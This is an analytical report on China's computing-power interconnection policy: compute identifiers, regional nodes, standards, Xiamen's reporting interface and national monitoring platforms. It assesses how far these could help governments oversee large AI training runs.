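# Computing-power interconnection standards and third-party market evaluation as instruments of AI oversight

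## What computing-power interconnection is, and what AI overseers want from computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to carry out calculations. The term also covers renting that capacity out. Computing-power interconnection links computing resources with different owners and chip types through common codes, interfaces and networks, so that a customer can find them and use them together. It is national policy in China, where the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads the work. The ministry wants data centres to list their capacity under a shared coding scheme, platforms to match that capacity with buyers, and independent bodies to assess whether the market works as its sellers claim.

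The policy's purpose is economic. Separately, AI governance researchers have argued that governments could monitor, and if necessary restrain, the development of advanced AI through the chips it runs on. Although it wasn't designed for that purpose, a national register of computing power resembles something these researchers have asked for.

### Units, prices and jobs

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Engineers rate a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s), and the capacity of whole data centres or countries in EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second). A modern AI chip peaks at very roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so a thousand of them have a combined theoretical peak of about one EFLOPS.

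The rating depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. The FP32 format takes 32 bits per number and FP16 takes half as many, and an AI chip typically performs FP16 operations several times faster. The National Data Administration's annual report on China's digital development, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), put national capacity at 280 EFLOPS in FP32. *从算力集群到词元工厂 全国一体化算力网建设催生产业新机* (2026), in the newspaper Economic Information Daily, gave an MIIT figure for June 2026 of 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16, covering only "intelligent" capacity, the Chinese term for computing suited to AI. Because the two figures differ in format and coverage, the roughly eightfold gap between them does not measure growth. The usable growth figure is the ministry's own, 177 percent in the year to June 2026, which implies about 790 EFLOPS a year earlier.

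Sellers usually rent AI chips by the card-hour, one chip for one hour. No job keeps a chip at its peak speed, so the number of operations in a card-hour depends on the job's utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieves. At 40 percent utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour.

Customers use those operations mostly in two ways. One is training, which produces a model by passing enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter for every token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the training compute, or total number of operations, is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation that is 6.25 million card-hours,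 or 26 days on 10,000 chips. At 20 percent, training the same model takes twice as many card-hours, which doubles the bill. Those 10,000 chips would be less than half a percent of China's intelligent capacity in June 2026.

Running a finished model takes less computation per token than training it, about two operations per parameter, but continues for as long as the model is in use. Economic Information Daily describes a "token factory" in Beijing, a data centre that sells a model's output by the token and produces 300 to 500 billion tokens a day. If it ran the model in the example at 500 billion tokens a day, it would take 90 days to perform as many operations as the training did. Training ties thousands of closely linked chips to one job for weeks, whereas answering users involves millions of small requests that an operator can spread over many sites. The same cards can often do either,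 and a seller who bills by the card-hour charges for both in the same way.

### The policy from 2022 to 2026

China's demand for computing is mostly in the east, where data centres are expensive to build, while the west has cheap land and power but few customers. In 2022 the government started "East Data, West Computing", a programme to direct eastern demand to data centres in the west. The programme now has eight hub regions and ten data-centre clusters, according to People's Daily in *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026).

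The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by MIIT and five other bodies, set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35 percent. It also called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half the rack space was filled, and for trials of a unified system for identifying computing resources. That December, five agencies, including MIIT, issued opinions on a single national computing network. According to *一體化算力網 2025年成型*, from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News, by the end of 2025 the hubs were to host more than 60 percent of new capacity and have a utilization rate markedly above the national average.

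MIIT followed in May 2025 with its own interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection). By 2026 the ministry wants a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules; platforms at national, regional and industry level; and links between the "public computing power" of the country's leading providers. By 2028 it wants standardised interconnection of public computing power more or less nationwide, creating a "computing-power internet" where users can find capacity in real time and draw on it as needed. The plan does not define public computing power, which matters a good deal because a large AI developer may keep most of its chips for itself.

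Commentators most often link the network to the central guidelines of October 2026, but accounts of those guidelines conflict. *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, in the newsletter Ginger River Review, said they called for an integrated national computing network, as did the opening of Economic Information Daily's report. Reuters, in *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026), covered a broad technology programme and did not mention the network.

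The text of the guidelines shows that the broad reading is correct. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (2026) titled them an opinion on developing "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's term for growth driven by technology. *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (National Law Review, 2026) cites an official who counted 19 tasks in the opinion. The computing network is one clause of the ninth task, in a list that also includes smart manufacturing, the industrial internet and a national blockchain network. The guidelines therefore confirm that China's top leadership backs the network, but they add nothing about how it should work.

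The government's instructions on the network itself appear in its other decisions that autumn. On 11 September Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on building the network, where ministers called for stronger monitoring and scheduling of computing resources, Huang Yanming reported for the Hong Kong news service etnet. In November MIIT and two other agencies published a roadmap to 2030 with targets for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards and faster links from the hubs to areas of high demand, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026), a report by the news site bdnews24.

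### Idle capacity, the problem behind the plan

MIIT explained its reasons in *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025), an official commentary on the 2025 plan. It said that too little of the installed capacity is in use, machines from different makers and locations work together badly, and supply does not match demand. The ministry wants to make computing power "as accessible and convenient as water and electricity", in the English wording of *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity* (Liang and Cui, 2025). Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told People's Daily that a data centre should be able to sell its spare capacity, just as a power station uses the grid to sell electricity that its neighbours don't need.

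The commentary doesn't give a figure for the idle share. In March 2025, Caiwei Chen's MIT Technology Review article *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused* cited Chinese outlets that put the unused share of newly built computing resources at up to 80 percent. That figure is secondhand and an upper bound, so I would not base a calculation on it. Falling prices also suggested idle capacity. Chen reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had fallen to 75,000 yuan from a high of about 180,000, which is a drop from about 31 yuan per card-hour to 13 over a 30-day month.

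"Idle" can mean racks with no servers in them, which worried the drafters in 2023, or working servers with no customer, which Chen described. Low utilisation is a third problem, in which chips run below peak during a job, and matching buyers with clusters more effectively does little to fix it. Chen's sources also blamed inexperienced investors, who had built for training just as demand moved towards running models, and the distance between many sites and the users who wanted quick answers. A shared catalogue cannot remove these causes. Interconnection should help a buyer find an empty cluster that suits the job, and faster links shorten some of the delay, but neither fixes a badly designed cluster.

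By 2026, advocates of interconnection were citing scarcity as well as waste. In an October article in the Party journal Qiushi, Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, called computing power a matter of national security, according to Ginger River Review. He argued that better networks would let China get more from scattered resources while advanced chips remain hard to obtain. Officials were still worried about overbuilding. On the day the article appeared, Xi visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia and warned against disorderly expansion.

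### What the plan's security tasks cover

None of this concerns the risks of AI. Two of the action plan's 16 tasks deal with security. Task 15 is about protecting communications networks and includes a national platform to support the security of the computing network. Task 16 requires providers and telecoms operators to meet their data-protection duties. Neither task covers dangerous models or what customers do with the capacity they rent.

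Elsewhere, the plan treats AI as a use to promote. MIIT lists it among the applications that interconnection should serve, and its list of markets for new services sold by the card-hour begins with training and running large models. The ministry also wants engineers to combine different makes of chip into clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 cards to train models with trillions of parameters.

Two passages come closer to oversight. Task 9 provides for monitoring the operation, security, performance and quality of computing facilities and services, with the stated aim of keeping supply and scheduling stable. In the closing section, the ministry tells officials to treat interconnection as an important means of modernising regulatory capacity in the information and communications industry. This is the language of telecoms regulation, and it would be a stretch to read AI control into it, but it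 does show that the ministry expects to supervise the sector better once the links exist.

China's leaders do discuss AI risk, but separately from the computing network. The tenth task of the October guidelines calls for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". It comes directly after the task that contains the computing network, but the drafters did not connect the two. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closer to connecting them in May 2026, when he spoke on a tour of computing sites of strengthening security across "infrastructure, models, data, and networks", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). The rest of his speech was about supply and efficiency.

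### Computing power as a handle on AI

The idea that overseers could use computing power as a handle on AI goes back, in the form now current, to a paper of February 2024 by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy the first two at almost no cost. Chips are physical goods, and the paper attributes four useful properties to them:

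- They are detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips, and the buildings that hold them draw conspicuous amounts of electricity.
- They are excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse them to a particular user.
- They are quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, look up their speed and work out how much they could have computed.
- Their supply is concentrated. A handful of companies design the best AI chips, make them, or build the machines that make them.

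Sastry and colleagues derive three uses from these properties. Visibility means a government knows who is developing powerful AI and with how much computing power, for instance because cloud providers report large customers. Allocation means steering capacity towards some projects and away from others. Enforcement means stopping or limiting a job that breaks the rules, by denying access or using controls built into the hardware.

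The paper argues from the properties of chips and has no trial to support it. It presents many of its mechanisms as ideas to explore, warns of threats to privacy and of concentrated power, and notes that better algorithms and hardware steadily reduce the computing power a given capability requires. Later work has narrowed the claim. Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is a good first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. Sara Hooker went further in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between computing power and risk is uncertain and shifting, so a fixed threshold will soon catch the wrong models. Toby Ord added in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers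 increasingly gain capability by using more computation when the model runs, which a count of training operations leaves out.

I think the narrower claim survives these objections. Large amounts of computing power are still a sign of activity worth examining, even if they are a poor measure of how dangerous it is. But the four properties apply unevenly to the Chinese instruments. Concentration of supply gives leverage mainly to the governments that host the leading chip companies, and China is subject to that leverage. A register doesn't change this, but it could add to visibility. A platform that schedules jobs already performs a kind of allocation, though it allocates by price and availability, whereas Sastry and colleagues had in mind allocation by the purpose of the job.

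For AI oversight, then, the instruments have to answer five practical questions:

1. Can officials see a large job? The training run in the example above would take up a very small part of national capacity, and its owner might split it among several sellers or run it on private chips.
2. Can they name its user? The buyer on the contract may be a reseller. A know-your-customer check, the provider's duty to establish who its customer really is, would have to reach the party behind the purchase.
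3. Can they measure it? An invoice in card-hours yields training compute only to someone who also knows the type of chip and the utilisation.
4. Can they judge its risk? A weather model and a model that helps its users break into computer networks may need the same number of operations. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the workload, the job that the customer runs on the rented chips.
5. Can they stop it? Somebody needs both the legal power and the technical means to interrupt the job, and in the example has 26 days in which to notice it, decide and act.

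## How identifiers and interface standards make computing power searchable and callable

Officials who want to spot a large training job first need to know which clusters exist, and sellers' catalogues make that hard. Each cloud company describes its capacity in its own terms. For example, one may quote speeds in FP16 and another in FP32. A buyer looking for 1,000 cards has to compare the catalogues by hand and then adapt its software to the seller it chooses.

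MIIT wants to replace this with compute identifiers and common interfaces for querying and using resources. Each identifier is a unique code that records a resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. In its commentary on the 2025 plan, the ministry described the result as capacity that outsiders can search, communicate with and call. Calling a resource means starting a job on it directly from one's own software.

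### From registration to the first job

Take a company in Gansu province that owns a cluster of 1,000 AI cards, with a combined peak of one EFLOPS in FP16, and wants to rent it out. It would deal with a node, a platform that registers, matches and schedules computing resources for a region or an industry. The official construction plan for these nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), lays out the procedure:

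1. The company registers at the node's service centre, a web portal that checks its identity.
2. The node's identifier management system assigns the cluster a unique code.
3. The code goes on file with the national node and then enters the regional library of identifiers. The cluster is now officially on the network and on the market.
4. The company connects the cluster to the node through a standard interface.
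5. A customer submits a request at the service centre, which searches for clusters with the right specification and for network routes to them.
6. A gateway reports the cluster's state and activity to the node, which passes the information on to the national node.

In a 2026 notice inviting firms to build industry nodes, Shanghai's authorities describe the second step slightly differently, with nodes obtaining the codes through the national node. Presumably the national node allocates blocks of codes and regional systems assign codes within them, much like telephone numbers. In a regional node, the local communications administration, which is MIIT's branch in the province, builds the system that assigns the codes the market uses, while companies build the portal and the matching systems.

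The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, has done much of the design work. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告(2026 年)* (2026) compares the code to a web address and calls it a C-URL. A C-URL should lead a scheduling program to a cluster and a network path that reaches it, much as a web address leads a browser to a page.

A browser finds the machine behind a web address through the Domain Name System (DNS), a hierarchy of servers in which each level points to the next. *基于算力标识符的类DNS解析机制研究* (Wang Runyan, He Yongchong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar three-level lookup for compute identifiers. In the node system, the natural levels would be the national node, the regional node and the provider.

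The gateway sits between the customers and the cluster. CAICT gives it two functions: translating between communication protocols and routing each request to the right resource. The node also reads the cluster's current state through the gateway. A cluster's owner and location may stay the same for years, but the number of free cards can change from minute to minute, so a catalogue without live data would soon send customers to full clusters.

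Calling a resource requires much closer agreement between customer and seller than searching for one, which takes little more than a shared description. A customer's program has to authenticate itself, request a number of cards for a period, deliver its software and data, follow the job's progress and release the cards at the end. If every seller handles these steps differently, the customer needs new software for each seller. MIIT therefore wants uniform calling interfaces and protocols, but its action plan only "encourages" providers to open their resource information to queries through gateways and programming interfaces, and only "promotes" the common calling interface.

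Even a perfect interface would not make different makers' chips compatible. CAICT reports that a company moving a model from one maker's chips to another's often has to rewrite much of its code. A customer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips could find a Huawei cluster in the catalogue and call it through the standard interface, but the job would fail. Engineers are working on intermediate software to bridge this gap. Until they succeed, the catalogue will list clusters that many customers can't readily use.

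### What the code records

The action plan applies the identifier to ordinary servers, AI clusters and supercomputers, and also to virtualised resources, containers and application programming interfaces (APIs). A container is a package of software that can share a machine with others. An API is a channel through which one program requests work from another, such as an answer from a language model. For the Gansu cluster, the record would look roughly like this:

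- Owner: the data-centre company
- Industry: information services
- Location: Qingyang, Gansu
- Type: intelligent computing
- Specification: 1,000 AI cards of a named model, one EFLOPS in FP16

The company might also sell containers on the same cards, and an API to a language model running in those containers. Each could have its own code, so anyone adding up capacity would need to know that all three entries refer to the same chips.

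None of the five attributes describes how the cluster is used. The record omits the customer who rents the cards, any end user behind that customer, the job, the number of operations performed, and the resulting model. A cluster that sat idle all year would have the same record as one that ran at 40 percent utilisation all year and performed about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The second cluster could complete the training run from the earlier example, at 9 × 10^24 operations, in 260 days.

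The system's designers have described richer identifiers. CAICT's version adds the network path and the resource's current load, which helps a scheduler find a cluster that is free and well connected. Liu Ruming and colleagues (2026), in *面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计*, describe how to collect and check identifiers and authenticate identities, and argue that their design describes resources more fully than existing systems do. These refinements help match supply with demand, but CAICT's additions do not include the customer or the job.

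Local platforms can collect far more through their own interfaces. The scheduling platform in Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, has an interface specification, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), for the data that computing centres send it every day. Its fields go well beyond the five national attributes:

| Information | National plan's five attributes | Xiamen's daily report |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Type and specification | Brand, model and nominal speed of each card |
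| Customer | None | Company name, organisation code and industry |
| Amount rented | None | Capacity per customer per day, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips |
| Intensity of use | None | Hourly utilisation of chips, memory and network for each customer |
| Job and resulting model | None | None |
| Accumulated operations | None | None |

From these reports, Xiamen's officials can identify the company on a lease and the size of the lease, but not how much computing the company does. The "usage" field records the capacity a customer has leased, in units of 10^15 FLOP/s, rather than the calculations it has performed. The centre-wide "usage rate" is likewise the share of capacity on lease, so a fully leased cluster would have a usage rate of 100 percent even if the customer left it switched off.

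A separate interface in the same specification transmits contracts and includes a table of codes for application scenarios, so the city may also learn the broad purpose of a lease. Each daily report also labels the type of resource pool, but the only value the format allows is "public", so a company reporting chips it keeps for its own use could not mark them as such.

One city's specification shows that a platform that already receives daily data from computing centres can also collect the customer's identity and hourly utilisation by adding a few fields. It is far from a national standard, and whether other cities collect the same data is a policy decision.

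### Three sets of rules and an unfinished guideline

The action plan calls for rules on procedure, markets and quality to cover problems that codes and interfaces don't address, such as a cluster going offline halfway through a job or a seller overcounting card-hours.

The procedural rules would standardise how each participant prepares its resources, connects them, schedules and runs jobs, and leaves. The provision for leaving suggests that the drafters see participation as reversible, which makes sense in a market but would be strange in a system of control. The market rules would cover how to measure, price and trade computing power, and how to protect privacy. The quality rules would cover trustworthiness and stability, for instance whether a seller who advertises 1,000 cards can keep them running for the whole lease. Third-party evaluators would check such claims.

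The rules on measurement matter most for estimating training compute. A card-hour is a vague unit until sellers agree on when counting starts and whether it continues while a faulty card is out of service. According to IT之家's *云、算力、Token 等新兴业务快速演进，工信部规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理工作*, MIIT's notice on data-centre billing calls for accurate counts of card-hours for AI computing and of tokens for calls to large models, and the ministry will look for a uniform billing unit. The implementation steps include trials of token billing in Beijing, Zhejiang, Anhui and Guizhou in August 2026. The notice is meant to protect customers from overcharging, but an auditor reconstructing a training run would need the same counts.

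In October 2025 MIIT published a draft guideline for a national system of computing-power standards and invited comments until 20 November. SESEC's *China Moves to Establish Comprehensive Computing Power Standards System*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, gives a target of more than 50 new or revised standards by 2027, divided into nine parts. Identifiers fall under interconnection, and tools for monitoring and trading fall under platforms. The other seven parts cover basic terms, facilities, equipment, links between computing and networks, applications, security, and energy and the environment. The guideline is essentially a work programme for standards committees, so even its final version would not oblige data centres to do anything.

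That final version is taking a long time. On 20 July 2026 the ministry's spokesman, Xie Cun, said the ministry would issue the guideline and promote standards for service capability and market pricing, Securities Times reported. On 12 September its chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, was still calling for faster drafting, according to the business news outlet Yicai. In its new five-year plan for the industry, which the Hong Kong news site HK01 covered that month, the ministry promises to keep working on computing-power standards and evaluation.

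Committees can write individual standards without the guideline. But the ministry aimed to have a fairly complete set by 2026, and in September of that year it had not finished the guideline, which specifies the standards the set should contain. The 2027 target also looks tight.

### Which standards firms have to follow

Chinese law distinguishes mandatory standards from recommended ones, which firms may choose to follow. Mandatory national standards have the prefix GB, and recommended ones have the prefix GB/T. Under the Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, nobody may sell a product or service that fails to meet a mandatory standard. The law reserves mandatory national standards for health and safety, national security, environmental protection, and the basic needs of economic and social management. Industry standards, such as the YD/T series for telecoms, and local standards are generally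 recommended. Industry associations also write standards that firms can choose to adopt.

Interconnection standards appear to be voluntary. The action plan relies on associations to build the system of standards, and its drafters talk about promoting the unified identifier but mention no penalty for providers that don't use it.

A recommended standard can still become hard to avoid. If a company publicly declares that its service follows the standard, the law holds the company to that declaration. A contract can include the standard, a regulation can refer to it, or a platform can make it a condition of entry. In Xiamen's interface, for example, computing centres classify their customers' industries with a code table from GB/T 4754-2017, a recommended standard. The centres have no general duty to use that table, but they cannot file their daily reports without it.

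The node system works the same way on a larger scale. Shanghai's notice requires "unified identifiers, unified standards and unified rules" of the nodes, which have to build to common specifications and connect through common interfaces. The code is voluntary, but a provider needs it to reach customers in the national market, while a company that trains models on its own chips and has no computing power to sell can do without it.

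Regulators can also pressure companies directly. The billing notice requires companies to inspect their own billing systems, verify that the systems conform to the standards and report their progress. The provincial communications administrations supervise them, and the ministry threatens measures against firms that evade supervision or harm their customers. Operators have reason to comply, because they need a telecoms licence to sell data-centre services in China. MIIT could use the same method to spread the compute identifier, and its reach would again be greatest among companies that sell capacity.

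### The European approach

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, addresses the incompatibility of cloud services by giving customers, including those who rent AI chips, a right to move to another provider or to their own machines. A contract may not require more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days is technically unfeasible, and must give the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. The provider may charge no more than its own costs for the switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date.

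Interoperability duties depend on the service. A company that rents out raw computing must take reasonable measures to help the customer achieve comparable results with the new provider. Sellers of platforms and software must open their interfaces free of charge. They must also comply with European interoperability standards from 12 months after the European Commission lists them in a central repository.

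These obligations are firmer than anything in the Chinese plan because they apply to providers whether or not they join a platform. Yet they produce no central register of who owns which chips. A customer who wants to leave already knows its provider and mainly needs its data back in a usable form. The Act does require each provider to publish the data formats and standards it supports, and the repository contains references to standards, but neither lists clusters, capacity or customers. China's planners need someone to keep a catalogue because they want to match buyers with sellers the buyers don't know.

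Another European law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, may come closer to managing capacity. The Commission announced it in April 2025 as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and CAICT's April 2026 report still listed it as planned. The act is very unlikely to bind any provider before 2027, because EU legislation of this size usually takes more than a year to get from proposal to adoption.

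### How much oversight depends on a common code

CAICT likens the identifier to an identity card, which can easily lead to the claim that a government cannot oversee computing power until every cluster has a common code. That claim has some merit. If the Gansu company offers its 1,000 cards on its own website, through the regional node and through a reseller, an official who adds up the listings will count 3,000. With a common code, the official could see that all three listings are for the same cluster. Officials could also link records that different bodies keep, such as the listing, the lease and the electricity bill, and follow the cluster when it changes hands.

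Xiamen tracks hourly utilisation per customer without the national identifier, which has no field in the city's daily report. The city's format identifies pools, servers and cards by separate ID numbers. Its most useful code for oversight is the unified social credit code, which every registered company has and which China introduced for other purposes. With such reports from ten cities, an official could use this code to add up everything one customer rents there, provided the customer rents in its own name.

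Where a few large firms own most of the chips, a government could require each of them to report in its own format and employ a handful of analysts to reconcile the reports. A common code therefore mainly makes oversight much cheaper, and it saves the most in a fragmented market with many small owners and resellers. China's public computing power seems to be such a market, though the private clusters of its leading AI developers probably are not.

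A shared vocabulary also doesn't make entries true. In Xiamen, each computing centre signs its daily report cryptographically. The signature shows that the report came from a holder of the centre's key and that nobody altered it on the way, but a centre can still sign a false number. Under the specification, a centre enters the highest value when a card's speed is a range, and the field has no place for the numeric format. The specification's sample data list one Huawei card's speed as both 280 and 300, and a second card's as both 280 and 200. These figures are only illustrations for programmers, but the format would accept any of them.

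According to the state broadcaster CCTV, a January 2026 MIIT notice on automated monitoring calls for a mechanism to check data quality. The design by Liu and colleagues also includes dynamic checks of the identifiers. Software can catch contradictions, such as a cluster with more cards on lease than it has registered. But to establish that 1,000 cards exist and run at the stated speed, someone has to count them, run a test calculation, or read the electricity meter. For a modern cluster of that size, the meter should show about a megawatt.

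Tests like these would work fairly well against sellers, whose commercial incentive is to overstate what they have. But a developer who wants to hide a training run can simply leave the cluster unregistered, and checking the catalogue's entries will not reveal it.

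## What the national platforms record, and how much computing power they cover

A register can help officials find a large training job only if it includes the cluster running the job and collects some data on how that cluster is used. China has at least four national platforms that gather data on computing power. Their published figures suggest that they cover from about 14 to about 60 percent of the country's AI capacity, depending on the platform. The 14 percent figure is for the node system, which MIIT designed to collect data about the market as well as the hardware.

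### Who builds and runs the nodes

MIIT calls the node system "1+M+N", for one national node, which already exists, and an open number of regional and industry nodes. The ministry had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The construction plan gives each regional node six systems:

| System | What it does | Who builds it |
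|---|---|---|
| Service centre | Registers participants, handles trades, schedules jobs | Firms |
| Resource aggregation | Connects providers' clusters and exchanges data with the national node | Firms |
| Selection | Searches clusters and network routes and recommends matches | Firms |
| Identifier management | Assigns codes and looks them up | Communications administration |
| Operation monitoring | Collects data on market activity through the gateway | Communications administration |
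| Security | Scans for vulnerabilities and assesses risks | Not specified |

The drafters describe the firms' three systems as market services and the communications administration's two as supervision. An industry node has neither supervisory system. It connects to the regional node instead and accepts supervision from the local authorities.

The plan provides for four kinds of participant besides the node's operator. Resource providers own the hardware. Resale and scheduling companies sell other people's capacity and distribute jobs. Application companies package capacity into services such as AI tools or cloud phones, and line companies supply dedicated network connections. One firm can have several of these roles, and the plan explicitly allows node operators to resell. In Guizhou, the provincial branches of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom will run the regional node with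 the power grid company, according to *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026), on the province's official website. The three telecoms companies also sell computing power, so they will compete in the market they run, which is a good reason to leave the monitoring system to the communications administration.

The workflow has five stages: entry, resale qualification, aggregation, scheduling and market monitoring. At entry, a provider registers and obtains its identifier, as the Gansu company did. The second stage applies only to resellers, who must register and pass an identity check before they may resell or schedule capacity. This gives the node a list of approved resellers, which should help an official who finds a reseller named as the buyer of 10,000 cards. But the published workflow does not require resellers to identify their customers. Aggregation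 then connects the clusters, scheduling matches them with requests, and monitoring covers all of this activity.

Local communications administrations and industry departments apply jointly to set up a regional node. For an industry node, they recommend a company or consortium from the industry. According to etnet, MIIT's February 2026 notice requires the builder to have registered capital of at least 50 million yuan (about $7 million) and enough funding to finish the project. The operator needs suitable premises, equipment and staff, no serious record of dishonesty in the past three years and, unless it is a public institution, a telecoms licence. Shanghai's notice adds that each industry will normally have one node, and that applicants who submit false documents cannot apply again. City officials review the applications first, and MIIT makes the final assessment. None of the conditions requires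 a company to be independent of the sellers or to have any knowledge of AI.

### The four monitoring flows

Each node collects data on what the plan calls resource, platform, scheduling and application business, and sends all of it to the national node. The stated purpose is to manage the computing-power market through the whole process. In regional nodes, the monitoring system gathers this data in real time through the gateway.

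The plan names the four flows but lists no fields for them. Judging by the participants, the resource flow probably covers the clusters' capacity and condition, and the platform flow probably covers registrations and trades. The scheduling flow presumably shows which cluster received which request. Data on the application business could matter most for AI oversight, because a company that sells an AI service knows what the service does and has some idea of who uses it. But this flow might contain only the number of cloud phones in operation.

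The gateway can also miss how a cluster is used. A customer could find a cluster through the node, sign an ordinary lease with its owner and log in directly. The node would then probably record little more than that the cards were occupied. Many regional nodes are still under construction. In September 2026 Guizhou was only promising to speed up work on its node, while Hubei formally launched its node at a conference in Wuhan that autumn.

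### What Xiamen's computing centres report

In Xiamen, whose municipal platform is separate from the national node system, the interface specification divides each computing centre's daily report into nine groups of indicators:

| Group | Content | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Resource pools | Number and name of each pool | Capacity |
| GPU servers | Ordinary processors, cores and memory in each server | Capacity |
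| Storage servers | Storage in terabytes | Capacity |
| Cards | Make, model and nominal speed | Capacity |
| Customers | Name, organisation code and industry | Business |
| Customer leases | Capacity on lease to each customer | Business |
| Transactions | Capacity sold and unsold, number of customers, new customers this month | Business |
| Centre status | Share of chips, memory and storage on lease | Business |
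| Customers' resource use | Hourly utilisation for each customer | Operation |

The last group is the most revealing. It has six utilisation rates, for GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work), ordinary processors, memory, storage, the GPUs' own memory and the network. Reading each rate once an hour produces 144 numbers per customer per day. They show how heavily a customer uses the hardware, but not for what purpose.

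The separate contract reports include the customer, the price, the start and end dates, a code for the computing scenario, a free-text description and attached files. The 13 scenario codes include smart transport, medicine, finance, agriculture and smart industrial parks, but none covers training a general-purpose AI model. A developer that rents cards to train one would have to pick something like "smart business", and officials would learn about the training only if the description or the attached contract mentioned it. A fourteenth code would be easy to add, but its accuracy would still depend on what the customer told the computing centre.

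### Four platforms that are easy to confuse

**The national computing-power internet service platform** appears to be the national node under a slightly different name. It issues identifiers and gathers the resources that providers register. Han Xia of MIIT's science and technology committee for the sector told the Wuhan conference that the platform had issued 11.98 million identifiers and gathered 362 EFLOPS of computing power by the end of September 2026, according to United Daily News.

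**The China Computing Power Platform** is older and began as an inventory of the country's computing resources. CAICT has been building it with industry partners since 2017, according to *中国算力平台：全国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik. Ten provincial platforms had joined by August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026. It also has a "computing supermarket" with more than 200 sellers and over 2,000 products.

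Xinhua reported in September that the platform had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide, and CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said the country could now establish how much computing power it has. The 31 provincial platforms had connected, but a provincial platform can be online while many of the province's data centres send it no data. According to CCTV, MIIT's January notice had also set a target of automated monitoring at "key computing companies" by the end of 2026. The September announcement did not mention those companies.

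**The national supercomputing internet**, begun in 2023, lets customers run jobs at many computing centres through one account. By September 2026 it had 1.7 million registered users, more than 250,000 GPUs and over 880 suppliers, according to Cao Zhennan, a vice-president of the supercomputer maker Sugon, cited in *Китайским национальным суперкомпьютерным интернетом пользуется уже 1,7 млн человек* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Global Times (2026) reported that the network's core node in Zhengzhou alone can offer customers more than 100,000 AI cards.

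This platform handles the jobs themselves, on average more than 300,000 a day. Since 250,000 cards can supply at most 6 million card-hours a day, the average job uses at most about 20 card-hours. The training run in the earlier example needs 6.25 million, so the operator would easily notice it if the customer submitted it as a single job.

**The National Data Administration's monitoring and scheduling platform** belongs to a different agency and is officially still a trial. *全国一体化算力网加快构建，20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), from the technology news site TMTPost, reports that the platform was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS of AI capacity in FP16 by late August 2026. TMTPost also reported that the supercomputing internet joined the platform the same day. The same 250,000 cards are therefore now part of two national platforms.

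### How much of China's AI capacity the platforms cover

National AI capacity stood at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026. The service platform's 362 EFLOPS would be 14 percent of that if the two figures measure the same thing, but there are reasons to doubt that they do.

The national figure covers only AI capacity, probably in FP16 like MIIT's figure for June. But Han described the 362 EFLOPS as "resources", without giving a type or number format, and the platform also gives identifiers to ordinary servers and supercomputers, which Chinese planners normally rate in other formats. For example, Shenzhen's infrastructure plan, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, set targets of 14 EFLOPS of general computing in FP32, 25 of AI computing in FP16 and 2 of supercomputing in FP64, the most precise of the three formats.

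If the service platform added up all three kinds of computing power, in the same proportions as Shenzhen's targets, AI computing would make up about 221 of the 362 EFLOPS, and coverage would fall to 8.5 percent. But if the platform rated its AI cards in FP32, their FP16 capacity would be several times higher, and so would the coverage. The 14 percent is therefore a rough guess until MIIT explains what it counted.

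The number of identifiers is even less informative. Dividing 362 EFLOPS by 11.98 million identifiers gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, or 3 percent of the peak speed of one modern AI chip. If each identifier covered a cluster the size of the Gansu company's, 362 identifiers would account for the total. Most of the identifiers therefore probably belong to ordinary servers, virtual machines and containers.

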